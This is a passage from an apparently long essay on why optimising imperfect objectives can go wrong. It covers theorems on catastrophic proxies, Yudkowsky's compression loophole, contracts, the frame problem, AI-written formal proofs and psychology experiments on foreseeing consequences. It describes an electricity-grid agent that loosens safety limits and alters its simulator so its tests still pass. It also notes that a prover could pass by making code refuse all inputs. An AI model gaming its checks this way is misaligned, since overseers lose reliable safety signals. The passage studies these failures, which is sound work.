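Marklund and colleagues acknowledge that assuming independence between outcomes is a limitation, and they relax this assumption in Theorem 2. They group the outcomes into cells. One cell might contain all the rescues in which your mother escapes unhurt. People value every outcome in a cell equally, and the optimiser has access to the grouping, but the value of one cell still gives no information about the value of another. The formula stays the same, except that a is now the attainability of the most attainable cell.

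Marklund and colleagues argue that generalising from single outcomes to cells is unlikely to help much, even though a cell should be easier to attain than any single outcome in it, because any of its outcomes will do. They consider a world without chance, in which similar outcomes are about equally attainable. In the extreme case, the outcomes in a cell are either all attainable or all unattainable. The cell is then no easier to attain than a single outcome, so the earlier example still needs 2.33 million bits.

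The opposite extreme gives a very different answer. Suppose each cell contains a million outcomes, and each outcome has its own independent one-in-a-million chance of being attainable. The chance that at least one of them is attainable is about 63 per cent:

2.33 ÷ 0.63 ≈ 3.7 bits

The number of bits needed is probably somewhere between four and two million. A fire that blocks the stairs prevents thousands of similar rescues at once, but a ladder might still reach the window. The range is wide enough to fit almost any view of how hard the problem is, and the theorem does not narrow it.

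A designer can usually remedy any particular failure. Marklund and colleagues describe an agent that runs an electricity grid and is rewarded for having few outages and passing simulated safety tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety limits that trigger them, then alters the simulator so its code still passes. The designer could forbid both changes, but Marklund and colleagues think there are too many possible failures to list in advance.

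### One wrong score

A designer might instead accept some errors and test whether the objective is close enough to people's values. Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026), in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, ask how strict the test would have to be. In their model, researchers train an agent until its values pass the test, then release it to optimise without limit. The agent's values count as catastrophic if unlimited optimisation reduces true value to its lowest possible level, whatever the starting point or optimisation method.

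Their simplest model has a finite number of states of the world, each worth between 0 and 1. The test limits the disagreement rate, which is the share of states that the agent values differently from people. Theorem 4.1 covers cases where people value some states more than others but value none at exactly 1. In these cases, a catastrophic proxy can pass the test if and only if the test allows at least one disagreement. One such proxy matches people's values for every state except the worst, which it values at 1.

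Cross and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that controls a switch for each of two trains approaching a junction. Sending one train onto the other track wastes time, and sending both makes them crash.

| Setting of the switches | Value to people | Score in the agent's objective |
|---|---|---|
| Both trains go straight | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Only train 2 turns | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Only train 1 turns | 0.4 | 0.4 |
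| Both trains turn and crash | 0.0 | 1.0 |

The agent is right about three of the four settings but causes a crash. With 20 switches there would be 1,048,576 settings, and an agent could be right about all but one of them and still choose the worst.

States that people regard as perfect give some protection. Theorem 4.2 applies when people assign at least three different values. A catastrophic proxy must then get every perfect state wrong, and at least one other state too:

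disagreement rate ≥ (number of perfect states + 1) ÷ number of states

If 100,000 of the settings of the 20 switches were perfect, an agent that disagreed with people about fewer than 9.5 per cent of settings could not be catastrophic in this sense. But it might still be unsafe, because it could give one crash a score of 1, the same score as the perfect settings. Whether it caused the crash would depend on how it broke the tie.

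The choice of scale also matters. If people rated both trains going straight as perfect, with a value of 1 rather than 0.9, the single error in the table would produce a tie instead of a guaranteed crash.

Cross and colleagues' second model has a continuous range of states, such as all the possible positions of a fixed number of atoms in a box. Neither people's values nor the agent's can jump between neighbouring states. The test allows the two to differ slightly everywhere and by more in a small share of cases. Theorem 5.1 shows that a catastrophic proxy can always pass, however small these limits are, as long as they are above zero. The proof adds a spike to the agent's score at the worst state. The spike can be so narrow that the test will almost never sample it, but an unlimited optimiser will still find its peak.

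A stricter test would rule out the spike by requiring the agent's score to be close to true value in every state. If the score were never wrong by more than 0.05, for example, optimising it could lose at most 0.1 of true value, because the score could be 0.05 too high for the agent's choice and 0.05 too low for the best state. Winter Cross, in *When is Unlimited Optimization Catastrophic?*, accepts that a test like this would exclude the worst proxies but doubts that anyone could carry it out. An error in one tiny region would break the guarantee, so researchers would have to be sure about every region.

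### Naming everything but weighing it wrongly

Both of these models treat a state as a single item with a score. Cross and colleagues also consider a model like Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's, where true value depends on several attributes. This time the agent's objective rises with every attribute that people care about, but it may trade them off at the wrong rates.

An optimiser with such an objective will end up on the frontier of what is possible, where it cannot increase one attribute without reducing another. By Theorem 6.1, if the attributes cannot grow without limit, some objective of this sort will lead to the point on the frontier that people like least. Cross and colleagues imagine an agent that runs a restaurant and values both the number of meals it serves and customer satisfaction. It could spend the whole budget on serving as many meals as possible and leave every customer dissatisfied.

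An objective that includes every attribute but weights them very badly can do worse than one that leaves out half of them. In the example of the recommender with four attributes, the best possible total was 20, and an objective that ignored diversity and well-being ended at about 14.1. If an objective includes all four attributes but gives revenue a thousand times the weight of each of the others, revenue takes almost the whole budget and the total is only about 10.

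A smaller error in the weights does much less harm. If the objective gives revenue only twice the weight of each other attribute, the program settles on about 7.6 points of revenue and 3.8 of each of the rest:

7.6 + 3.8 + 3.8 + 3.8 = 19.0, or 18.9 before rounding

That is within 6 per cent of the best possible result, even under unlimited optimisation. Extreme allocations use up a lot of the budget in this example, and the result might be worse under other budgets. As Cross and colleagues point out, the damage depends heavily on the shape of the set of possible outcomes.

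### Would training produce a catastrophic proxy?

Cross and colleagues prove that a catastrophic proxy exists and can pass the test, but none of their theorems gives the probability that training would produce one. They acknowledge that the spike in their proof is not particularly natural. A railway company has little reason to expect its agent to learn the value of every safe setting perfectly and then rate a crash above all of them.

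To estimate the probability, someone would have to say how likely training is to produce each possible objective. People often assume that simpler objectives are likelier, meaning those that a shorter computer program can describe. But the length of a program depends on the programming language. Cross reports in *The probability of an event under a simplicity prior* that choosing a suitable language can make the probability of a given event as large or as small as one likes. A general preference for simplicity therefore cannot determine the probability, and researchers need to know what errors real training tends to produce.

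The railway with 20 switches shows how much the pattern of errors matters. Suppose people value the best setting at 0.9, and the agent is wrong about 1 per cent of settings, or roughly 10,500. If training gives each of these a random score between 0 and 1, about 1,050 of them will score above 0.9. The agent will then almost certainly choose a setting it has scored wrongly, which is in effect a random one. If most settings cause a crash, this one probably will too, even though nobody constructed a spike at the worst state. Errors that change smoothly from one state to the next, like the doubled weight on revenue, can be nearly harmless.

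Marklund and colleagues' theorems are less open to the objection that they rely on one contrived proxy, because they cover every objective that contains too little information. But the theorems average over possible values and worlds in which values have almost no pattern for the optimiser to learn, and someone who thinks training produces sensible generalisations can reject that assumption. The theorems also describe an optimiser that knows the world and fully maximises a fixed objective. Developers usually stop training early and release a model with fixed parameters, so it is not explicitly maximising anything when people use it. Marklund and colleagues leave open when such models are safe, and they prove that a suitably limited optimiser can do better than the contemporary baseline even when its objective contains very little information.

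The researcher Katja Grace, in *But exactly how complex and fragile?* (2019), suspects that the usual examples, in which one person writes down a list of values and forgets something like consciousness, exaggerate the difficulty. She compares this to describing a face by hand and forgetting the nostrils. A machine-learning system trained on many faces also learns an imperfect model of them, but the faces it generates usually look right. Grace thinks learned values might similarly be slightly wrong without leading to a worthless future. She also suggests that a hundred people writing down values for a hundred years might come much closer to getting them right than one person writing for an hour.

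A commenter on Grace's post replied that a maximiser would look for mistakes in its model of human morality and exploit them. Generating a typical face is a different task from finding the image that a program rates as most like a face. Marklund and colleagues cite a 2015 finding by Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune that image-recognition networks could be highly confident about pictures that people could not recognise. This result, like the decline in quality of chatbots that strongly optimised a learned reward, shows that a search can find errors in learned objectives. Neither result shows that the search usually ends at the worst possible state, and the chatbots only gave worse answers.

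Grace puts more weight on whether people can correct the errors. She agrees that imperfect values would be a serious problem if an AI system suddenly took over the world and kept its first values for ever, though she doubts that they would destroy everything of worth. If AI systems gained influence gradually, people could modify or replace them along the way. The result would depend on whether people corrected the systems' values faster than the systems gained control over decisions. Grace points out that companies and political processes already pursue aims that do not match broad human values, and that laws and social pressure push them back, imperfectly, towards those values. But such correction still faces Wiener's problem of machines that work faster than people can follow.

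## What stops a person from listing the consequences in advance?

A designer who doubts that anyone could correct an optimiser in time might try to work out everything it could do before she starts it. She could then rule out whatever she disliked. The argument that she cannot do this runs as follows:

1. The author of an objective approves it because of the options she has thought of.
2. The optimiser searches a larger set, which may contain an option that scores higher and that she would reject.
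3. The larger set has too many options for her to check them all.
4. She cannot avoid the checking by predicting what the optimiser will choose, because it is better at searching than she is.
5. Therefore, she cannot list the consequences of her objective in advance.

A person could write a very long objective and still not know which option would score best, so this difficulty is separate from the number of bits a safe objective must contain.

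### An option the author missed

Yudkowsky's *Unforeseen maximum* illustrates the first two steps with a 2009 talk by the AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber. Schmidhuber proposed that curiosity is a drive to get better at compression, which means describing data in fewer bits by finding a pattern in it. According to a live report by The New Atlantis (2009), he said that what matters is how the number of bits a learner saves changes as it learns, not the number itself. A robot in a dark room would be bored, because its surroundings are already completely compressible. Music gives it more to discover, and a caricaturist who captures a famous face in a few lines has found a very short description of it.

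As Yudkowsky recalls the talk, Schmidhuber proposed this improvement in compression as the best and most moral goal for an AI, and expected a machine with that goal to do science and make art. During questions, Yudkowsky suggested that the machine would do something else. It could build a device that encrypts a very regular stream of ones and zeros, shows the machine the result, and later reveals the key. Without the key the stream looks random, so the machine can't compress it at all. Suppose the stream is a million bits long, and the key and a short instruction for rebuilding the stream take 300 bits:

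improvement = 1,000,000 − 300 = 999,700 bits

The machine can repeat this with a new key as often as it likes without learning anything about the world.

Schmidhuber had foreseen that a machine that simply liked compressible data would sit in the dark room for ever. He avoided that by rewarding improvement in compression instead, but this left another loophole open. He may also have been claiming less than Yudkowsky remembers, since The New Atlantis describes the talk as a theory of human curiosity, art and humour, but the measure is flawed either way. *Compression Progress, Pseudorandomness, & Hyperbolic Discounting* (Looks, 2010) makes a similar objection, credited to someone called Rayhawk, that some things count as interesting by Schmidhuber's definition but do not interest people. Schmidhuber is still developing the idea, but for a narrower purpose. *Interestingness as an Inductive Heuristic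 for Future Compression Progress* (Herrmann and Schmidhuber, 2026) studies it as a way for self-improving systems to identify which tasks or data are likely to lead to further progress.

The story shows that an intelligent author can miss a bad option, but not that everyone must, since a member of the audience thought of this one before the session ended. Yudkowsky suggests that people naturally search for options that are normal and that they would like, so a strange and worthless option does not occur to them. Experiments on how people generate options can test that explanation. He also points out that watching the machine during development may not help, because a machine that cannot yet build the encrypting device might do science and art, and so appear to confirm its author's expectations.

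### A billion combinations

A more careful author might go through the options systematically. Suppose a household robot's plan has 30 yes-or-no features, such as whether it moves the sofa or opens a window. The number of possible plans is:

2³⁰ = 1,073,741,824

She would need 34 years to check every plan, even at one a second without sleeping. Ten more features would raise that to almost 35,000 years. Checking a random sample would hardly help, because a sample of 1,000 plans has only about a one-in-a-million chance of including the plan that scores best.

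But she does not have to check the plans one at a time. If each feature is either harmful or harmless regardless of the others, 30 checks are enough. Some harms come from pairs of features, as when the robot uses bleach and an ammonia-based cleaner on the same floor and produces a poisonous gas. Checking all 435 pairs would take her about seven minutes at the same rate, and checking all 4,060 groups of three would take just over an hour. She would need something like a billion checks only if harm could depend on many features at once. The large number of possible plans therefore does not establish the third premise by itself. It also matters how much the features interact, and in many ordinary tasks most of them hardly do.

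A more serious problem is that nobody gives the person a list of features to combine. Even if Schmidhuber had examined every combination of subject, method and artistic style, he would not have come across a machine that sends itself encrypted zeros. Counting combinations shows how long it takes to search the possibilities a person has described, but she may have left some out.

### Predicting the win but not the moves

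A person who skips the search can only partly predict what the optimiser will do. Yudkowsky and others have used chess to explain why. In 1997 IBM's computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in a match. Its programmers were much weaker players than Kasparov. If they could have predicted each of its moves at the board, they could have beaten him themselves by playing those moves. But they had built it to search for moves that led to strong positions, so they had good reason to expect it to play well, and could be more confident about the result than about any particular move.

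The argument depends on what someone can work out in the time available. Deep Blue followed fixed rules, so a person with enough paper could in principle have calculated any of its moves. But it examined roughly 200 million positions a second, and a person checking one a second would need more than six years to get through one second of its work. The programmers could also have run a copy of the program to see its move before it played. People can take the same precaution whenever a machine produces a plan and waits for approval. They can then see what the machine would do next, though a weak player who sees a strong program give up its queen may not understand why until several moves later.

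The programmers of a chess program cannot foresee its moves, but this does no harm because the program's objective is to win, which is also what they want. If the objective is only a proxy for what they want, they can be confident only that the program will score highly on the proxy. The designers of the content recommender described earlier could have predicted that advertising revenue would rise without knowing what the program would sacrifice to raise it.

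Deep Blue's programmers could also predict that it would never move a bishop along a row, because it searched only legal moves. They could predict this without knowing which move it would choose. The fourth premise is therefore true of which option an optimiser chooses, but not of every fact about that choice.

### When people are the optimisers

People are also often surprised by the results of their own plans, even when no machine is searching more widely than they are. Robert Merton's 1936 paper, *The Unanticipated Consequences of Purposive Social Action*, discusses several causes. People lack knowledge, and often have to act before they can get more. They make errors, such as assuming that what worked last time will work again. They may want an immediate result so much that they ignore other consequences. A public prediction can also change what it predicts. Merton's example was Karl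 Marx's forecast that workers would become steadily poorer, which helped to prevent that outcome by encouraging them to organise.

Merton called another cause "basic values". Someone who believes that a value requires an action may regard that as reason enough to act, and not consider what else the action will do. Merton took his main example from the sociologist Max Weber. Some Protestants regarded hard work and frugal living as religious duties. Working hard and spending little tended to make them rich, and the wealth gradually undermined the frugal way of life that had produced it.

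If Merton is right, people who specify values they are sincerely committed to may be among the least likely to look for bad results. Yudkowsky similarly worries that people on AI projects who are attached to a noble goal may resist the criticism that it would make a bad objective, even after someone has explained the problem. Unlike the size of a search, this obstacle has an obvious remedy, which is to ask people who do not share the commitment. Merton classified the causes and gave examples, but did not measure how often each one operates. He also warned against assuming that unforeseen consequences are always undesirable.

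The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart argued in *The Concept of Law* (1961) that legislators have two handicaps, "relative ignorance of fact" and "relative indeterminacy of aim". Suppose they ban vehicles from a park to keep it peaceful, with cars and buses in mind, and then a child arrives with an electric toy car. The legislators did not foresee this, so they were ignorant of a fact. They also never decided whether the child's enjoyment is worth a little less peace, so their aim is indeterminate on this point.

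Hart's second handicap means that even a complete list of consequences would not be enough. Someone given accurate descriptions of a billion outcomes would still have to judge each one, and she might have no settled opinion about many of them. Hart thought it would be a mistake even to want a rule detailed enough to settle every case in advance, because legislators would then be deciding cases before they could see what was at stake.

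### Why contracts have gaps

Commercial contracts are a good test of how many consequences people can list in advance, because the parties have money at stake and can pay experts to anticipate problems. Economists and lawyers who study contracts still treat gaps as normal. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, give the example of a promise to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200. The promise looks complete, but the parties presumably do not expect the seller to deliver if a hurricane destroys the crop, or the buyer to pay if the peas are rotten.

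Some gaps occur because nobody thinks of a circumstance, and others because a court would have no way of checking whether it had arisen. A party who knows about a gap may also keep quiet, since mentioning it would give away valuable information. But many gaps are a sensible economy. Suppose a clause would cost $200 to draft and would save $10,000 if a one-in-a-thousand event occurred. On average it is worth only $10, so the parties should leave it out. If they leave out a thousand such clauses about unrelated events, the chance that at least one of the events occurs is:

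1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 63 per cent

The parties can therefore expect to be surprised, but they can't say by what. They were still right not to draft all the clauses, because doing so would have cost $200,000 to avoid an average loss of $10,000. The calculation would change if one of the thousand events could ruin them.

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield argue that the same things happen when people design rewards for AI systems, and that mistakes in those rewards are "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable". They compare a robot that earns a reward for moving boxes across a room with a person who is paid by the box. If a vase appears in the way, the robot knocks it over. The person walks round it, although her contract does not mention vases, because she knows she might have to pay for the damage, lose her job or reputation, or feel ashamed. Lawyers call such unwritten obligations implied terms,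 and courts and customs supply them when a case arises.

Contracts work despite their gaps because the parties rely on someone to fill them later. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conjecture that AI systems will need to draw on outside norms in a similar way. They consider writing those norms down in advance as impossible as writing a complete contract. For example, if the boxes hold equipment that injured people urgently need, nobody cares about the vase. But if those people regard the vase as sacred, and think that breaking it will anger the gods and slow their recovery, the vase may matter after all. Courts can fill gaps in contracts, but they cannot put right every mistake. A court can award the price of a vase, but it usually acts after the damage, and money cannot make up for every loss.

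### Which consequences are worth considering?

A person listing consequences also has to decide which ones to leave off. The computer scientists John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes encountered a version of this problem in 1969, while using formal logic to describe how one person could telephone another. They had to state that someone who has a telephone still has it after looking up a number. A description of this kind might need a separate statement for every combination of an action and a fact that the action doesn't change, so 50 actions and 200 facts could require 10,000 statements. McCarthy and Hayes called this the frame problem.

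Logicians later found compact ways of saying that nothing changes except what an action affects. The philosopher Daniel Dennett's 1984 essay *Cognitive Wheels* addresses the remaining question of how anyone knows what an action affects without considering everything. Dennett imagined a robot whose spare battery is on a wagon in a room with a time bomb. The robot pulls the wagon out, but the bomb is on the wagon too. Its designers build a second robot that works out the side effects of its actions before it acts. The bomb goes off just after this robot has proved that moving the wagon will not change the colour of the walls. A third robot, designed to ignore irrelevant consequences, is still identifying thousands of them to ignore when its bomb explodes.

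People manage better than Dennett's robots, since they don't think about the colour of the walls before moving a wagon. They seem to have learned from experience what usually matters. But experience is a less reliable guide to unusual plans, which an optimiser that searches widely may well produce. A reviewer can overlook an effect that is in plain view because similar effects have never mattered before.

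Even someone who knew what was relevant would have to stop somewhere, because consequences continue for ever. In *Consequentialism and Cluelessness* (2000), the philosopher James Lenman imagined a bandit in ancient Germany who spares a pregnant woman on a whim. Over two thousand years later, one of her descendants is Adolf Hitler. The bandit could not have foreseen this, yet the distant effects of his mercy were far larger than the immediate ones. Many everyday acts may have effects on this scale, because they also change who is born. Lenman concluded that we are clueless about the overall consequences of our actions, and he saw this as an objection to theories that judge acts by their consequences.

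One reply is that unknown effects cancel out when we decide what to do. Sparing the woman might lead to a tyrant, but so might killing her, and without evidence that one is likelier, neither possibility gives the bandit a reason to kill her. The effects cancel only in expectation, as Hitler's victims show. The philosopher Hilary Greaves accepts a reply of this sort for simple cases in her 2016 paper *Cluelessness*, but thinks it fails in more complex ones, where we have reasons to expect large effects in both directions and no good way to weigh them. For instance, saving children's lives through a charity may affect the later size of a population, which could be good or bad.

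The reply that unknown effects cancel out does little to reassure someone who writes an objective for an optimiser. The bandit did not choose mercy after comparing millions of options, so there is no reason to expect its unknown effects to lean one way. An optimiser does compare options, and the highest-scoring ones tend to sacrifice other things that need the same resources, so she has no reason to expect these effects to cancel. She can more reasonably set aside chance effects on who is born generations later, because leaving the optimiser switched off would also have unknowable distant effects.

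### Setting limits without a list

Someone who gives an objective to a strong optimiser usually cannot list every consequence, and might not know what to think of them if she could, but she may still be able to say something true about all of them at once. An engineer designing a lift, for example, can estimate the heaviest likely load without listing everyone who might ride in it. She then chooses ropes that could hold many times that load, and this safety margin covers combinations of passengers she has never imagined.

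A safety margin protects only against the kind of danger it was calculated for. The designers of the Tacoma Narrows Bridge in the United States allowed for the steady pressure of very strong winds. In 1940, a wind of about 40 miles an hour set the deck twisting until the bridge collapsed. Making the bridge stronger against steady pressure would not necessarily have saved it, because the collapse came from twisting, which the designers had not included in their calculations.

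A mathematical proof can cover an unlimited number of cases exactly. If the last step of a program replaces any number above 100 with 100, we know without testing any input that the program will never output 101. Formal verification applies the same method to whole programs. It used to take an enormous amount of work. *Pre-QED* (Lim, Tu and colleagues, 2026) notes that the core of one operating system, seL4, took about two person-years to build and twenty to verify.

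Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports a project with the company Theorem in which the AI model Claude wrote such proofs for 123 open-source libraries, collections of code that other programs use. The libraries already had fuzz tests, which feed a library many random inputs to see whether it crashes. Anthropic and Theorem automatically turned each test into a theorem stating that the test never fails. Claude then wrote a proof, and a separate program checked it. The proofs cover 239 tests and took a few weeks, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026). Each proof shows that, on a simplified model of a computer, the program will finish without a crash, a memory error or a failed check for any input smaller than 64 megabytes.

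The number of possible inputs of that size has more than 150 million digits, so nobody could list them, but the proofs cover them all. Claude also found hundreds of bugs, including some that appear only with inputs of tens of megabytes, which random testing would be unlikely to reach. Nobody has to trust Claude or read its proofs, which are typically about 600,000 lines long. *Prediction* (Kleppmann, 2025) had argued that it doesn't matter if an AI model writes nonsense, because the checker rejects any invalid proof and makes the model try again.

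A proof can therefore protect people from cases they never listed, but it guarantees only the property that someone chose to prove. Lim and colleagues illustrate this with a small invented library that reads data in pieces. Its fuzz test opens a file, reads from it once and closes it, and a proof can show that this never fails. But the library checks each request against the length of the whole file instead of the part still unread. If a program asks for 40 bytes of a 64-byte file and then for another 40, only 24 remain, and the library reads 16 bytes beyond the end. The theorem is still true because it covers only the fuzz test, which never reads twice.

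Lim and colleagues propose replacing the fuzz tests with ones that allow every legitimate sequence of requests, and have published such tests for 29 libraries. These are harder to prove, because the sequences can be of any length. Someone also has to decide which sequences are legitimate. In the researchers' system, AI agents work this out from the code and its documentation, and people check the result. Lim and colleagues conclude that the main difficulty is now deciding what to prove, rather than how to prove it.

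A property that a program is meant to satisfy can itself be met in a way nobody foresaw. Claude was allowed to fix bugs it found in the libraries, so it could have stopped a library from crashing by making it refuse every input. Anthropic and Theorem therefore penalised changes to the code, gave extra credit for proving which inputs a change affected, and audited the changes. *Verified but Vacuous* (2026) distinguishes between a proof that a checker accepts, one that refers to the specification, and one whose specification captures what people require. A specification that every program satisfies is useless, but a proof can still refer to it and pass the checker.

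Crashes suit automated testing because almost everyone agrees that they are bad and a computer can detect them. But a banking program may send money to the wrong account without crashing. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) describes such mistakes as conflicts with the implicit rules for how software should work, and reports that they rarely trigger the failures that automated tools detect. Anthropic tested four ways of using AI models to find them, and the simplest worked best. Models can therefore help find violations of unwritten rules, but unlike a proof, a search does not guarantee that none remain.

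The same reasoning applies to a household robot. If its owners can prove that it never leaves the kitchen, they do not need a list of the things it might break in other rooms. Keeping the robot in the kitchen protects even vases they have forgotten or not yet bought. But it protects the rest of the building only if the robot's effects stay in the kitchen too. A robot in the kitchen can still flood the flat below by leaving the tap running.

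## How well do people foresee consequences in experiments?

The owners of a kitchen robot won't shut off the water unless somebody thinks of the running tap. Since the 1970s, psychologists have measured how much people leave out when they list possible actions or possible causes of a failure. Most participants were students working on everyday problems, and none had to predict what a powerful optimiser would do. The experiments are still useful because they measure how much people miss under easy conditions and whether they realise it.

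### Ideas about parking

In the early 1980s a group led by the psychologist Charles Gettys asked students at the University of Oklahoma how to solve the university's parking shortage, with no time limit. To score the answers, the researchers pooled everyone's ideas and sorted them into a tree (Gettys, 1983, *Research and Theory on Predecision Processes*). Its limbs were broad strategies, such as building more spaces or reducing the number of people who need to park, and its branches were particular ways of carrying them out. Other people then rated how good each idea was.

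A student's score was the total rating of her best ideas, which the researchers compared with the total for the same number of the best ideas on the tree. Suppose the two best ideas on the tree are worth 100 and 80 points, and her own best two are worth 80 and 20:

80 + 20 = 100, compared with 100 + 80 = 180 for the tree

The typical student produced 11.2 ideas, of which two or three were good enough to be serious candidates. The tree contained 25 such ideas. About two thirds of the students suggested a high-rise car park, which the student newspaper was discussing at the time. Only 7 per cent thought of the highest-rated idea, which was to improve the trolley and other local transport.

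In a second experiment, the researchers offered one group of students up to a dollar for each good idea and another group 50 cents for each idea of any quality. Neither group did significantly better than students who received no bonus. The students also underestimated how many good ideas they had missed, typically guessing two or three when there were more than 20. Gettys compares this to high blood pressure, which patients do not notice. He argues that people judge whether a list is complete by searching their memory for more items, and that this search fails for the same reason the first one did.

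Some people do much better. In *Ability and Expertise in Act Generation* (Engelmann and Gettys, 1983), 12 graduate students in psychology suggested ways for their own department to attract and keep good students. Most spent about an hour and a half on the problem and then had a week to think of more ideas. They averaged 26 different ideas each, and the most productive student had 63. Nine of the 12 had at least one idea in every broad category, and the other three missed only one.

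But the pooled list contained 180 ideas, so the average participant had found only 14 per cent of them. Twelve people with 26 ideas each make 312 suggestions, which means that the average idea on the list occurred to fewer than two of them:

312 ÷ 180 ≈ 1.7

The students' ideas overlapped so little that a thirteenth student would probably have added several more. The 180 ideas are therefore a minimum, as Engelmann and Gettys acknowledge.

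The graduate students' knowledge of their department does not seem to explain their success, because they also beat undergraduates on a problem where neither group was expert: helping a penniless Canadian student who was not allowed to work. Engelmann and Gettys credit divergent thinking, the ability to come up with many different answers to an open question. The graduate students scored nearly twice as high on a test that asks for unusual uses of common objects, and people who scored higher tended to have better ideas for helping the Canadian. However, the researchers calculated this correlation across both groups together, so another difference between graduate students and undergraduates, such as practice at long, open-ended tasks, could also have produced it.

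### From actions to outcomes

Someone who writes an objective needs to foresee outcomes as well as actions. Gettys's laboratory studied outcomes much less than actions, but one pair of experiments suggests how people can go wrong when they try to think of possible outcomes. Students read about a young man who takes over a small-town Ford dealership when his father dies. Each student had to write a convincing story in which the business succeeded or failed, because of either the man's personality or the economy. They then wrote at least five other stories about what might happen.

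The later stories tended to rely on the same causes as the first. Students whose first story focused on the owner's personality kept writing about it and tended to ignore the economy. The first story did not affect how many later stories ended in success or failure, so a student could imagine both good and bad endings and still consider only one kind of cause.

A follow-up experiment found that students remembered the case history well, whichever story they had started with. But once they had taken the man's poor marks and frequent changes of subject as signs of laziness, they found it hard to interpret those facts another way. Similarly, a design team that began by imagining a robot breaking a vase might list many other breakages without considering that the robot could cover up the dirt.

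### Missing branches

In 1978 Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein tested whether people notice gaps in someone else's list. They used a fault tree, a diagram that sorts the possible causes of a failure into branches. Engineers use these to estimate the risk of accidents in systems like nuclear power stations, but this one was about a car that would not start. The full version had branches for the battery, starting system, fuel, ignition, engine and mischief, and one for "all other problems". Participants estimated how many out of 100 failures belonged to each branch.

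Other participants saw a tree with three of the branches missing. The instructions warned them that the named categories probably did not cover everything. If they had allowed for the missing causes, the share they gave to "other" would have matched the combined share that people with the full tree gave to "other" and the three missing branches. Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1980), in *Facts vs. Fears*, report the results:

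| Participants | Missing branches | "Other" should have been | "Other" was |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29 students | Starting system, ignition, mischief | 46.8% | 14.0% |
| 26 students | Battery, fuel, engine | 61.1% | 22.7% |
| 16 car mechanics | Starting system, ignition, mischief | 44.1% | 21.5% |

The students who saw the second tree could only put a flat battery under "other", yet they gave that branch less than the battery alone had received on the full tree. The mechanics, who averaged about 15 years' experience, allowed for roughly half of what they should have, and the students for about a third, so expertise helped a little. In another experiment, people who saw a tree with missing branches also thought the car was less likely to fail at all, which suggests that a short list of dangers can make something seem safer.

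Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, found that the broadest reason participants underestimated "other" was availability. People judge how likely something is by how easily examples come to mind, and the missing causes did not come to mind. Russo and Kolzow also tested two less damning explanations. Participants may have trusted whoever drew the tree to include the main causes, which would make a small "other" a sensible guess. They may also have been unsure where a cause belonged, and counted some ignition faults under the battery. The experiments varied how credible the tree seemed, and had people list causes and sort them into branches as separate tasks. Trust explained none of the error. Confusion about categories added to it where the designer of the tree could not make them clear.

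Professional engineers make similar omissions. Slovic and colleagues describe the Browns Ferry nuclear power station in Alabama, where a single fire damaged all five emergency systems for cooling the reactor core because the designers had not separated the electrical cables that controlled them. In another example, seven internationally known engineers predicted how high an embankment could rise before the clay beneath it gave way. Each gave a range meant to have an even chance of containing the answer. Three or four of the ranges should have contained it, but none did.

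### Effects that arrive late

The German psychologist Dietrich Dörner noticed that people who write to newspapers about complicated political problems tend to think they could do much better if given the chance. He and his colleagues gave people that chance in computer simulations, where they had to deal with the side effects of their decisions.

One experiment simulated Tanaland, an imaginary region of Africa whose inhabitants farmed and kept cattle. Participants had almost unlimited power to improve people's lives. Many began well by improving medical care and the food supply, and by drilling wells so that the herds could grow. But the population grew faster than the harvest, the cattle ate the pasture bare and the wells used up the groundwater. These measures usually caused a famine some years later.

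In another experiment, participants had to control the temperature of a cold-storage room by hand, using a dial that took effect only after a delay. When nothing seemed to happen, many people turned the dial further, and the temperature swung too far in one direction and then in the other. They were controlling a single variable and could watch it continuously, so the size of the problem cannot explain their difficulty. They reacted to the current temperature without allowing for changes that were already on the way.

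Dörner also asked 48 people to act as mayor of a simulated town, Lohhausen, for ten simulated years. In *The Logic of Failure*, he reports that successful and unsuccessful mayors proposed explanations about equally often, but the successful ones were more likely to test them.

These simulations are better evidence of the kinds of mistakes people make than of how often they make them. Each imaginary world had its own rules, researchers seldom repeated an experiment, and they did not control for what participants already knew. Some participants may have failed because they did not know how the simulation worked, rather than because they did not think ahead. Later experiments with simpler systems also found that people perform poorly when effects are delayed or indirect.

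### Why some options never come to mind

Yudkowsky suggested that people overlook strange options because they naturally search for normal ones that they would like. In *Generating options and choosing between them rely on distinct forms of value*, Morris, Phillips and colleagues offer a mechanism that supports part of this. They propose that people store a rough value for each action, averaged over past occasions. These values bring a few candidate actions to mind, and people then work out which one suits the present situation.

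To separate thinking of options from choosing among them, Morris and colleagues asked people to imagine that they had just had dental surgery and had to avoid seeds, moist food and anything that needed much chewing. Participants chose a dinner and then listed every dish that had crossed their minds. They rated 66 per cent of these dishes as better than average in general, but only 49 per cent as better than average for someone with those restrictions. Of the dishes they finally chose, 85 per cent were above average for the situation. People chose well among the dishes they thought of, but their usual tastes had largely determined which dishes came to mind.

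Past value also affected which options came to mind even when it was plainly irrelevant. Participants first learned how many points each month would earn them, then had to name a month whose third letter comes late in the alphabet. Months that had earned more points came to mind more often, though the effect was small.

People do sometimes think of bad options. The months that had earned the fewest points also came to mind more often than those in the middle, so a familiar disaster may be easy to remember. People are more likely to overlook options that nobody has tried, because these have no stored value to bring them to mind. This is an inference, since every dish and month in these experiments was already familiar.

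Choosing from a short list is usually a good strategy. In a simulation with 1,000 possible actions, Morris and colleagues found that an agent with limited time did best by examining between two and 12 of them, unless its stored values were already a perfect guide. The agent sometimes missed the best action but saved a great deal of effort. This works well for choosing dinner, because missing the best meal does little harm. It works less well for writing an objective, because even one option the writer misses may be the one the optimiser chooses.

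### What AI researchers expected

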